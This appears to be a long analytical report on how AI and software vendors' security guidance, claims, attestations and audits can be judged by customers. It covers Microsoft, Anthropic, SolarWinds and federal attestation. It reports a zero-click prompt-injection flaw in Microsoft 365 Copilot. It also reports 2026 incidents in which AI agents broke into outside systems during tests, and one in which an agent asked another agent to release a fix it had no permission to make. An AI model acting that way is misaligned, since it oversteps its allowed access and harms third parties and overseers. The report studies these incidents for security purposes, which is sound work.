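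Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* adds that a tool registered under an unexpected name can bypass rules that refer to its usual name. Strict mode also prevents this, so there is little reason to run the toolkit in production without strict mode.

The launch post also claims that the toolkit is the first to address all ten risks on a list for AI agents by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks. "Address" is generous for the first risk, goal hijacking, which often happens through prompt injection. According to the page on limitations, the toolkit does not detect injected text that corrupts an agent's reasoning. It can still stop many of the harmful actions that follow, which matters most to the hospital.

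There is little independent evidence so far. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit* reports that outside testers published 15 ways to bypass the toolkit but called its architecture sound on paper. In September 2026 the toolkit was still a public preview, and Rubinlake had found no documented use in production.

People who approve tool calls may also make unsafe decisions under time pressure, which Microsoft's threat model lists among the remaining risks. The design of the approval request can raise or lower this risk. Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026) describes a switch for Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building agents, that pauses chosen tool calls until a person decides. The person can approve the call once, approve it for the session or deny it.

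"Approve for the session" is convenient, but it presumably removes the protection from later calls to the same tool. If the nurse chose it at nine for a genuine email to an outside doctor, the stranger's request at ten would go through without review. The hospital would do better to reduce approval requests with narrower rules, for example by adding the outside clinics it works with to the list of allowed addresses.

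### Security rules as text for coding assistants

Companies also write security rules for the AI assistants that write their code. According to Wiz, a cloud security company, most popular coding assistants load a rules file, a text file of standing instructions for a project. A rules file could say "never use strcpy". These rules are still written guidance, and the language model may not follow them.

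One file in a public collection from GitHub, meant for coding assistants that write agents, requires human approval before an agent sends email or deletes records. AI-5 has the same requirement, but the file is much further from enforcing it, because the coding assistant has to follow the text and then write approval code that works.

Project CodeGuard is the best-documented set of such rules. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, Cisco released it as open source in October 2025 and later donated it to the coalition. Cisco tested the rules by generating code with and without them for each of 2,717 programming prompts in nine languages. Static analysis tools reported 415 problems without the rules (about 15 per 100 prompts) and 264 with them (about 10 per 100), a fall of 36%.

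This is a good result for a set of text files, and the reduction was statistically significant in all three of Cisco's experiments. But Cisco developed the rules and ran the test, so an independent replication would help. Some of the reported problems may also be false alarms.

Counting static analysis findings may understate the need for the rules. A gate that ran the same tools on every build would have stopped all 415 problems without a rules file. Adding the file would have left developers 151 fewer problems to fix, which saves time but doesn't make the released code safer. The rules would improve security mainly by preventing flaws that static analysis can't find, and the count leaves those out.

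Such flaws may well be common. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe* describes results from SusVibes, a Carnegie Mellon benchmark for coding agents. The best combination of agent and model solved 61% of the tasks with working code, but only 10.5% with code that was also secure. So about five in six of the working solutions had a vulnerability. The model was Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, and newer models may do better.

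AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends deterministic tools, which give the same result every time, for any condition that somebody can write as a rule. It recommends a model's judgement for questions that need context. For example, a ban on strcpy belongs in the build, where a scanner can enforce it. "Make sure users can only open their own messages" is harder to turn into a pattern, so it fits better in a rules file, followed by a review.

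### Google's framework and dependence on one vendor

Google published its Secure AI Framework in 2023 as six broad principles, such as extending existing security measures to AI and automating defences. Parts of the framework have counterparts in Google's cloud. An administrator can restrict which models people use from Google's catalogue, much as with AI-1, and a service called Model Armor screens prompts and answers. The platform can enforce a list of models exactly, but a customer has to test Model Armor to find out how much it catches, as with Microsoft's filters. The principle of judging AI risks in the context of the business has no obvious equivalent as a rule, because a platform lacks the necessary information about the business.

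If the mail company uses both clouds, it has to write its list of approved models in two formats. Tools that cover several clouds only partly solve this. Amazon's Security Hub can now assess Azure resources, but AWS's *Configuring Security Hub CSPM to integrate with Microsoft Azure* says that no single control checks both AWS and Azure.

Microsoft's written advice also points to its own products. The benchmark's worked example for AI-6, a logistics company that plans routes with AI, uses eight of them, including Defender, Sentinel and Purview. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance From Policy to Runtime Enforcement* similarly contrasts NIST's vendor-neutral framework for managing AI risks with Microsoft's architecture, which turns the same concerns into controls on its own platform.

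Enforcement requires some of this dependence. Only the platform that carries out a deployment can block it, so a gate at that point has to use the platform's own identifiers and rule format. The underlying requirement is easier to transfer to another platform. Microsoft maps each AI control to other standards, including NIST's SP 800-53, and "deploy only approved models" means the same thing on any cloud.

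Rules for tool calls can be more portable, because they run next to the agent. Microsoft's toolkit has a permissive open-source licence, and its core works without Azure. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes an integration with Strands, an agent framework from AWS, so customers of AWS, a direct competitor, can use the toolkit too. In June, Microsoft (2026) added an open specification for controls at five points in an agent's run, including before a tool call and before the final output. Microsoft presents the specification as a way to avoid depending on one vendor.

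These claims are credible for the code but less so for the project. In the launch post, Microsoft wrote that agent governance was "too important to be controlled by any single vendor" and that it hoped to move the toolkit to a foundation. By September it hadn't done so, and Rubinlake found that one maintainer made most of the contributions. If Microsoft lost interest, as it seems to have done with Counterfit, the licence would let customers keep using the toolkit, but somebody else would have to fix its flaws.

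Customers also depend on the vendor in a less visible way, because it decides what gets a check. Azure's content filtering rules check the settings of Azure's own filters. If the mail company bought a better filter elsewhere and turned Microsoft's down to avoid blocking messages twice, the dashboard would probably report a violation, even though the company's customers were safer. A manager who works from the dashboard may then spend a week on that violation and no time on human approval, which no rule checks.

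The mail company can make it easier to switch clouds by keeping its list of approved models and its rules for tool calls in its own repository, in a plain format, and generating each platform's version from them. Moving AI-1 to another cloud would then mean rewriting one short rule, but replacing eight monitoring products would take much longer.

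## What a company's own use of its guidance tells customers

Before the mail company hands its monitoring to a single cloud vendor, it will want to know how well the vendor protects its own systems. Vendors often reply that they follow the guidance they publish. This is usually true in some sense, but a careless vendor can say it almost as easily as a careful one, so the claim alone should hardly change a customer's mind.

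### What Microsoft claims

If a vendor follows its own advice, customers might infer that the advice is practical, that the vendor has a reason to drop anything useless because it has to do the work itself, and that the vendor's products are safer. The last inference matters most to a buyer and needs the most evidence.

Microsoft's *Security development and operations overview* says all the company's software development teams "must follow SDL requirements". A second person has to review code before it enters a release branch and can block it. Automated tools look for common flaws and for passwords left in the code, and teams need to fix what the tools find before a build can pass its security review. The claim is more specific than most because some of these checks can block code or a build. But "must" describes a rule, and Microsoft doesn't give the share of releases that met every requirement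 or the number that went out with an exception.

In the 2019 AI guide, Marshall and colleagues claimed that their mitigations already protected Microsoft's products and services, though some of those mitigations still needed research. They didn't name the products, so a customer can't tell how many of the mitigations a particular product has.

Microsoft says that the SDL leads to fewer and less severe vulnerabilities "at a reduced development cost". If so, other companies have a good reason to copy it, but Microsoft's own use of the SDL is a weaker sign of commitment to security, because following guidance that saves money doesn't show what a company would do when security is expensive.

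Microsoft's claim that it follows its own guidance mainly suggests that the advice can be put into practice, though perhaps only by a company of its size. Microsoft warns other companies that "Having security policies is not enough", and that processes and automation take time and effort to build. A mail company with 300 engineers may not be able to spare people for that work.

### When a claim is informative

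Economists use the word "signal" for something a seller does that lets buyers infer a quality they can't observe. A claim works as a signal only if careful firms make it more often than careless ones. If C means that a vendor is careful and S that it makes the claim, then

P(C | S) = P(S | C) P(C) / [P(S | C) P(C) + P(S | not C) P(not C)].

Take 1,000 vendors, of which 30% are careful. Say that 95% of the careful vendors and 80% of the careless ones claim to follow their own guidance, while 90% of the careful and 20% of the careless would pass an outside test. (All these numbers are invented.)

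| What the customer learns | Careful vendors | Careless vendors | Chance that the vendor is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| It makes the claim | 285 | 560 | 34% |
| It does not make the claim | 15 | 140 | 10% |
| It passes the test | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| It fails the test | 30 | 560 | 5% |

The claim raises the customer's confidence that the vendor is careful by only 4 percentage points, because a careful vendor is just 1.2 times as likely as a careless one to make it. A careful vendor is 4.5 times as likely as a careless one to pass the test, but about a third of the vendors that pass are still careless because most vendors were careless to begin with.

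A vendor's silence about whether it follows its own guidance is more informative than a claim that it does. A vendor that won't make the claim has only a 10% chance of being careful, so it is still worth asking.

The size of these changes depends on the share of vendors that are careful, but the pattern is fairly robust. If that share were 60%, the claim would raise a customer's belief that a vendor is careful to 64%, and the test would raise it to 87%.

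Some of the 80% of careless vendors who make the claim believe it, because a manager can sincerely think that teams follow a rule nobody measures. The others make it because it is profitable. If the claim brings in $1 million of business and being caught would cost $5 million in lost sales and legal penalties, a cynical vendor makes it whenever the chance of being caught is below 20%. That chance is tiny for a vague claim like "We follow our SDL", because the vendor can respond to almost any flaw by saying that no process catches everything. Falsely claiming that "Every model we released this year passed a red-team exercise first" is much riskier, because one counterexample would refute it. Specific claims should therefore be better at separating careful vendors from careless ones.

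### The Exchange Online intrusion

The most thorough public examination of Microsoft's security is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which concerned email rather than AI. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board, a US government body with members from industry, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul".

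The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's systems used such keys to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in, so anyone with the key could forge a login. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. But it replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped doing so that year after a large cloud outage, before it had finished building an automated system. No alert warned anyone that the key was too old. A separate flaw allowed a key for consumer accounts to give access to business accounts too.

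Replacing the key therefore depended on people carrying out a procedure, much as written guidance does, and the old key kept working when they didn't. Automatic replacement would have been a safe default, and the Board concluded that with it the key would no longer have been valid in 2023. Keeping the key secure had also come to risk disrupting service, because the manual procedure was linked to an outage that customers noticed.

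The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using an alert the department had written and a log available only to customers with a premium licence. The Board also found that other large cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. Its descriptions of those protections cite meetings with the providers, who had an incentive to present their systems well, so this comparison is less solid than the findings about Microsoft.

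For a customer deciding how far to trust a vendor's word, Microsoft's public account of the theft may be the worst part. In September 2023 the company published a post saying that the hackers had probably obtained the key from a crash dump (a copy of a program's memory saved when it fails). Soon after, it established that it had no evidence of any dump containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November that the post was inaccurate, but corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft had argued that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, reasoning convincingly that nobody can tell whether the same route is still open without knowing how the key was stolen, and that customers who believed the post couldn't take that into account.

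None of this proves that Microsoft's claim about the SDL was false. The Board's findings on the company's culture concern how Microsoft managed keys, detected intruders and informed the public, not whether development teams wrote threat models or ran scanners, so every team could have met its SDL requirements. But the Board concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away" from the priority Bill Gates gave security in his 2002 memo. Microsoft has required the SDL since 2004, so customers who relied on that claim would have had no warning that the culture, on the Board's account, was getting worse.

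### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, after the intrusion but before the Board reported. The Board wanted the chief executive and directors to publish a reform plan with specific timelines, and suggested that Microsoft consider giving new features lower priority until security had improved substantially.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months into security. If the figure is right, it is a strong signal, since a company that didn't care about security would hardly pay for that much work. But customers can't check the figure. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, a commentary on a technology news site, rejected Microsoft's claim that this was the largest such effort in history, because the company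 had not halted development of its main products as it did in 2002. The commentary still said Microsoft seemed sincere. A halt is a poor measure of how much work a company does, but customers can see it for themselves.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) contains the latest progress figures, all of them self-reported.

| Figure from July 2026 | What a customer still can't tell |
|---|---|
| 99.97% of pairs of users and devices have login protection that resists phishing | How many pairs remain, and what they can reach |
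| Default settings keep 83% of build pipelines away from unapproved sources of software packages | Which products the other 17% build |
| More than 732,000 resources are no longer open to the public | How many still are |
| Microsoft fixed more than 550,000 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software | How many remain, and how long the fixes took |

The percentages are more useful than the counts because they show how much is left to do. The 83% figure is probably the most useful, since it directly measures how widely a protection is on by default. It is also more believable because it isn't very flattering.

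Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) gives a total of 28 objectives in April 2025. If that total hasn't changed, about one objective in nine had reached its target more than two and a half years into the initiative, and the summary doesn't give the status of the other ten. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) maps the work to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risks. The mapping helps customers see which kinds of risk the work addresses, but it doesn't provide outside confirmation of the numbers.

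The figures mostly concern logins, networks and build systems, where the 2023 problems occurred. None of the figures in the July announcement measures protection against prompt injection or data poisoning. They give customers reason to think somewhat better of Microsoft's cloud, but are weak evidence about its AI products.

### The Copilot flaw

In June 2025 the startup Aim Security disclosed CVE-2025-32711, a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Office programs. Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that an attacker could have reached a company's private data without any user clicking on anything. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

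Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before any customers were affected. The company also said that nobody had exploited it in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Customers have little way to check either statement, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, suggested that Microsoft had followed its own guidance. He said the company had tried to block this kind of flaw at several points and failed because AI is so unpredictable. Microsoft's engineers had apparently foreseen the threat and built several defences, which is what a good threat model should lead to. Even a team that answered every question in the 2019 guide could have shipped this flaw, because the guide doesn't cover prompt injection.

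Microsoft's response looks worse. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Gruss called five months very long for a flaw like this. He said one reason was that it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about the vulnerability. Aim sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from alarm, but the dates are specific and Microsoft publicly thanked the company for its report. Siva Kumar and other Microsoft engineers had listed incident response among the gaps in machine-learning security in 2020, and if Gruss is right, some of their colleagues had to learn about this attack in 2025 while trying to fix it.

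ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) describes a later flaw that also put emails and files at risk, although this time the victim had to click on a link. Copilot is one of the most widely used assistants, so researchers have more reason to examine it, and two flaws a year apart don't mean that it is less safe than its competitors.

### Anthropic's advice and its own practice

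AI laboratories make similar claims about their own security. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends "two-party control" for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy the most advanced models. Under this rule, nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An engineer who needs access has to give a colleague a business reason, and the access is temporary. Anthropic also recommends NIST's SSDF and SLSA, a framework for securing the steps that turn source code into a finished release. Using both would let a customer trace a model back to the company that made it.

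Anthropic said it was "in the process of implementing" these practices. This is more candid than "we follow them", but harder to refute because the company gave no completion date. Anthropic later followed through to some extent, listing two-party authorisation among the security measures in its report on ASL-3, the safeguards for its more capable models.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, gives a more recent and much more detailed account in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. He says Claude models write about 80% of the company's new code. Written coding guidelines used to be hard to enforce, so the security team now puts them in rules files for Claude and updates the relevant file when an agent finds a new type of bug. Several agents and conventional code scanners then review each change, and the test stage includes a gate.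 People must approve changes to the most critical code and check a sample of the changes agents approved elsewhere.

Clinton also describes a failure in which an agent that investigates incidents had no permission to change code, so it asked another agent that did to release a fix. A human reviewer stopped this. Clinton concluded that limits should restrict what an agent can access and do, including through other agents, rather than rely on its instructions.

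This kind of account is better evidence than a general claim, because a careless company would find it harder to invent so many details and would be less likely to include an embarrassing one. But the article also promotes Anthropic's products, and only insiders can check most of it. The public accounts also don't settle which systems still require two people under the 2023 advice if agents can approve some code without a person reading it.

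### The 2026 test incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

Anthropic then searched its own records and on 30 July reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could measure what they could do, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment left them connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had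 deliberately given it internet access.

The delay in detecting the incidents is the most damaging part for Anthropic. In a critical letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar pointed out that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its systems would ever have caught the incidents by themselves. That seems a fair reading of the timeline, although later routine checks might have found them.

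Two-party control would probably not have prevented these attacks. Anthropic's 2023 advice was meant mainly to protect models from theft and misuse, whereas here the models were attacking other people's computers. The SSDF is more relevant because NIST's 2024 profile for AI added a high-priority task to monitor development environments continuously for suspicious activity. Going three months without noticing an intrusion falls well short of that task's purpose. But Anthropic made its statement about the SSDF before the task existed, and the environment belonged to another company.

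Clinton's account can also be accurate, because it covers the agents that write Anthropic's own code. Customers can easily mistake a claim about one part of a company for a claim about all of it.

A simple check might have caught the mistake in the test environment. Before each test, a program inside the environment could try to reach an outside website, and the test would start only if the attempt failed. This wouldn't have helped in the British case, where the connection was deliberate.

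Anthropic's corrective steps include real-time monitoring, stronger isolation of test environments and stricter controls on training, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* also reports new rules for outside testers and the transfer of 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether the model attacks more than it is allowed to.

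These are sensible steps, but they also show gaps in earlier practice. A company that adds real-time monitoring after an incident previously had too little in that place, or none.

In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its existing filters, which were meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters had not covered its contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A customer who read about the filters in 2025 would probably not have guessed such a large exception existed.

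### How much an incident should count

Careful companies have security incidents too, and they may be better at finding them, so these incidents don't show that the companies fail to follow their own guidance.

Suppose that, of the same 1,000 vendors, 10% of the careful ones and 24% of the careless ones have a serious incident in a given year. The careful vendors find and disclose nine in ten of their incidents, the careless ones find and disclose a third, and outsiders expose the rest.

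| What the customer learns | Careful vendors | Careless vendors | Chance that the vendor is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had an incident, with no further details | 30 | 168 | 15% |
| It found and disclosed the incident itself | 27 | 56 | 33% |
| Outsiders exposed the incident | 3 | 112 | 3% |

An incident alone halves the customer's belief that the vendor is careful. If the vendor found and disclosed the problem itself, that belief barely changes, going from 30% to 33%. So a customer who punishes every disclosed incident equally will drive away some of the more careful vendors and teach the others not to disclose incidents.

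A vendor that discloses an incident can lose sales and attract investigations, and a careless vendor with more to hide would lose more. Disclosure is therefore some evidence that a vendor is careful, but only if the vendor could have stayed silent, which is clear in few real cases.

| Case | How it came to light | Did the company have a choice about disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Online, 2023 | A customer noticed | Hardly; it also delayed correcting its explanation |
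| Copilot flaw, 2025 | Outside researchers reported it privately | Not much, since the researchers planned to publish |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | The victim disclosed the attack | Some; it could have tried to hide its agents' part |
| Anthropic's three incidents, 2026 | Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure | Quite a lot, although victims might have traced the attacks |
| Anthropic's missing filters, 2026 | Anthropic's own risk report | Apparently yes |

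On this evidence, Anthropic gets more credit for disclosing problems than for detecting them quickly. Microsoft gets little credit for either in the Exchange case, although the Cyber Safety Review Board said the company cooperated fully with its review.

Disclosure could lose its value as a signal if customers start to reward it, because careless vendors can publish minor incidents in great detail and keep quiet about serious ones. Incident counts are also a poor basis for comparing companies of different sizes. Microsoft has more than a billion customers and attracts some of the world's most capable attackers, while a small vendor may have a clean record only because nobody has attacked or examined it.

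Customers can more easily judge how a company responds to an incident, especially if outsiders review it. OpenAI has published an independent review of its incident by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In early September Anthropic was still planning a review with METR. Customers can check whether that review is published more easily than they can check whether 150 engineers really moved to security.

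## Attestations, audits and security statements that can be checked

A company has more reason to keep its security claims accurate if a regulator can take it to court over them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, over such claims in October 2023. One of the disputed claims was that SolarWinds followed a secure development lifecycle, which the SEC could compare with internal documents. The case was not about AI, and it ended without a finding of liability.

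### What SolarWinds told its customers

SolarWinds makes software that organisations use to manage their computer networks. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in updates to its Orion product, and thousands of customers installed them. Much of the SEC's case against the company concerned a "Security Statement" SolarWinds had put on its website in 2017. According to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024), when customers asked about security, staff regularly sent them links to the statement.

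In its security statement, SolarWinds claimed that its development lifecycle included vulnerability testing, regression testing, penetration testing (simulated break-ins) and product security assessments. It also claimed to follow NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, monitor its network and have good controls on passwords and access. The SEC compared these claims with the company's own records.

| Public claim | Internal record, according to the SEC |
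|---|---|
| Penetration testing is part of the lifecycle | In December 2017 Brown reported no such testing of internal security or of systems facing the internet |
| The lifecycle follows standard practices | In 2019 the company rated its secure development lifecycle 2 out of 5 |
| Access controls are good | In 2018 all three parts of the business scored 1 out of 5 for limiting people's access to what they need |
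| The company follows NIST's framework | In 2018 more than 75 of about 300 ratings were 0 or 1 |

In January 2018, managers complained that "we don't do some of the things that are indicated in" the statement. The SEC alleged that they left it online and planned to make it true later. It also alleged that in 2019 Brown told a customer that problems had been fixed when they were only partly fixed, so that a sale could go ahead. These allegations never went to trial.

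The penetration-testing claim looks like the easiest to disprove, because it depends only on whether a test took place. The claim about following the NIST framework is harder to disprove. The SEC cited a 2019 assessment against 325 controls from NIST's larger catalogue, SP 800-53, in which SolarWinds had a practice in place for 21 and none for 198. The other 106 needed further review, so the share of controls in place could have been anywhere from 6% to 39%. SolarWinds replied that meeting those controls had nothing to do with following the framework. That argument has some merit, because the framework is partly a self-assessment tool, and a company can use it and still give itself the lowest score. But a customer who reads that a company follows the framework "with layered security controls" will expect those controls to exist.

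### What the court decided

On 18 July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds but let the fraud claims about the Security Statement go ahead, because the alleged internal practices contradicted what the company had told the public. He was ruling on SolarWinds' motion to dismiss, which requires a US judge to assume that the alleged facts are true and decide whether they would amount to a violation.

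According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024), the SEC's claims about every disputed part of SolarWinds' security statement survived dismissal, but the judge analysed only access controls and passwords. The claim about the security development lifecycle (SDL) therefore went forward without a ruling on what would make that part of the statement false. Other companies can't use the decision to work out how much testing they need before claiming to have an SDL.

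Engelmayer also dismissed claims based on press releases, blog posts and podcasts because he considered the statements in them too general for investors to rely on. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend "we take security seriously" over "we perform penetration tests", although customers learn more from the second.

The two sides reached a settlement in principle on 2 July 2025, but it fell through, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). On 20 November they agreed to end the case, and SolarWinds and Brown paid no penalty. Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), the SEC can't sue them again over the same conduct, and they gave up any claims against the government arising from the case.

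The SEC gave no detailed reason for the dismissal. It repeated in its announcement, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), that the dismissal was "in the exercise of its discretion" and did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. So the 2024 ruling remains a warning to companies that publish specific claims, but a weaker one than it first seemed. The ruling also protects customers only indirectly, because the SEC argued that the statement misled investors. A hospital that buys software from a private company would probably have to rely on its contract or on consumer and fraud law.

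### The US government's attestation form

In 2021, after the Orion attack, President Biden ordered new software security rules for the US government's suppliers. From 2022, government policy allowed federal agencies to use most newly developed commercial software only if its producer had attested to following secure development practices from NIST's SSDF.

CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) contains the final version of the form. In it, a company's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, declared that to the best of their knowledge the company "presently makes consistent use" of the listed practices. The company also promised to notify agencies if it stopped. Wilfully giving false information could be a crime. Claims about some of the practices would be much easier to disprove than claims about others.

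| Practice on the form, shortened | What could show that the declaration was false |
|---|---|
| Enforce multi-factor login in development environments | An account that needs only a password |
| Run vulnerability checks before each release | A release with no record of a check |
| Run a programme for outsiders to report flaws, and deal with reports on time | A report that missed the programme's own deadline |
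| Record the origin of code and components "to the greatest extent feasible" | Proof that the company could easily have recorded more |
| Make a "good-faith effort" to keep source code supply chains trusted | Perhaps an internal email admitting there was no effort |

Outsiders can check only the third practice without the company's help, because the researcher who reported the flaw knows the dates. To check the others, an agency would need internal records, which the form didn't require companies to supply.

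An appendix links the form's requirements to 31 of the 42 tasks in SSDF 1.1. The 11 missing tasks include threat modelling.

The form doesn't mention AI models. It applied to an AI assistant sold to an agency, since the assistant is software, but the signatory attested to practices "for code developed by the producer". The form doesn't specifically address training data or weights, which NIST's AI profile covered a few months later. Software available to anyone free of charge was out of scope, which presumably includes most downloadable models. Outside components built into a product were also out of scope, although the producer had to take steps to reduce the risk from them.

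Suppose the mail company had sold its spam filter to a federal agency. Its chief executive could have truthfully signed the form on Thursday, the day after the spammer poisoned the filter, because the developers used multi-factor login, the scanners ran before release and the company knew where all its code came from. The attestation would also have remained binding for later versions, so the company could have retrained the filter every night without signing again.

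### The end of the mandate

On 23 January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), the office's director calls the old rules "unproven and burdensome" and argues that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must now keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set security requirements that match their own risks. They may still use the form, or write contracts that require suppliers to list their software's components on request.

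The change was not a complete surprise. The Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the collection of attestations into federal procurement rules, according to *Software De-Simplified* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

Steve Lipner, who runs the industry group SAFECode, disagrees with much of Vought's reasoning. He writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the form was not especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme already does what it requires. His main concern had been that it covered too little of the SSDF. One attestation was valid for every agency, whereas separate requirements may force suppliers to prepare a different package for each. Agencies also didn't need to use scarce expertise to write their own rules. *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), by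 the law firm Morrison Foerster, predicts more uncertainty for companies that sell software to the government.

Lipner seems right about the paperwork. CISA estimated that each response would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. Adopting the practices takes far longer, but an agency should want to know if a supplier finds multi-factor login too burdensome. Many of his members sell software to the government, so they benefit from having one form, but agencies with few security experts probably do too.

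Vought has a better case when he calls the process unproven, since neither he nor Lipner gives any figures on whether suppliers that attested had fewer flaws. Lipner goes too far when he writes that agencies could know that these suppliers were implementing best practices, because an agency knew only that somebody had signed a declaration saying so. The threat of prosecution made a deliberate lie riskier, but a chief executive who had never asked whether the scanners ran could still sign to the best of their knowledge.

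A better reform might have kept the common form and added a few records, such as the scan report for the latest release. Vought's memo allows an agency to request such evidence, but a small agency may not know what to ask for.

### What an outside assessor adds

Instead of having its chief executive sign the federal form, a supplier could attach a report from an approved assessor who had examined its practices. Agencies had to keep the report from the public, so other customers couldn't learn much from it.

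An assessor can compare what a company tells customers with what its staff write in internal reviews. If the SEC's allegations were accurate, an assessor at SolarWinds could have noticed a problem from the Security Statement and Brown's presentation alone. The company usually pays the assessor, which is a reason for some caution, but the assessor's professional reputation is also at stake.

For AI, the most common certificate of this kind is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. Amazon's cloud division announced its certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. An auditor first reads the company's policies, then visits or interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company follows those policies. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

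At the mail company, the auditor would ask who is responsible for AI risks, whether anyone has assessed the assistant's risks, and what happened after the last test found a problem. The company must also list the standard's suggested controls that it uses and justify leaving out the others. If its policy requires a red-team exercise before every major release, the auditor would ask for the report on the latest release, confirm that a manager read it, and check that engineers dealt with the findings.

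None of this requires the auditor to attack the assistant. If the report records three successful attacks out of 300, and the company's own limit is five, the process worked as intended. The auditor may question the limit, but the standard gives no number to replace it. The company could also switch to a much weaker model the following week and keep its certificate, as long as it followed its procedure for changes.

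An audit that samples releases can miss failures to follow the required process. Suppose a company made 500 releases in a year and skipped a required test for 25 of them. An auditor who picks 25 releases at random has about a 27% chance of finding no skipped tests.

Anthropic's certificate was probably still valid in 2026, when its models broke into outside systems during tests and nobody noticed for about three months. The auditor did not necessarily make a mistake, because an audit of management processes would not normally check a contractor's test environment for internet connections. A buyer should check which services are listed in a certificate's scope and ask separately for attack results on the particular model.

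### New audit duties

Governments are now starting to require or encourage audits of AI developers, but an AI audit doesn't necessarily cover secure development.

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, starting in 2028, of large frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The mail company is much too small to qualify, but its model supplier might. How much the mail company can learn about secure development from the audit depends on the auditor's criteria. For example, if the auditor checks whether the supplier follows its own safety framework, the audit covers protection of the model's weights only if the framework does. A weakness in the build pipeline might not appear in the report.

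California's registry lists auditors. It can help a buyer find out who carried out an audit, but a listing sets no requirements for how an AI company builds its software.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Secure development could count as one of the internal controls, but each company would largely decide that for itself. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it gives a customer less to rely on than the old federal form, which carried the risk of prosecution.

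The EU's AI Act deals with attacks on models more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks that extract confidential information. The article therefore covers at least the effects of secure development, although it doesn't prescribe a particular lifecycle.

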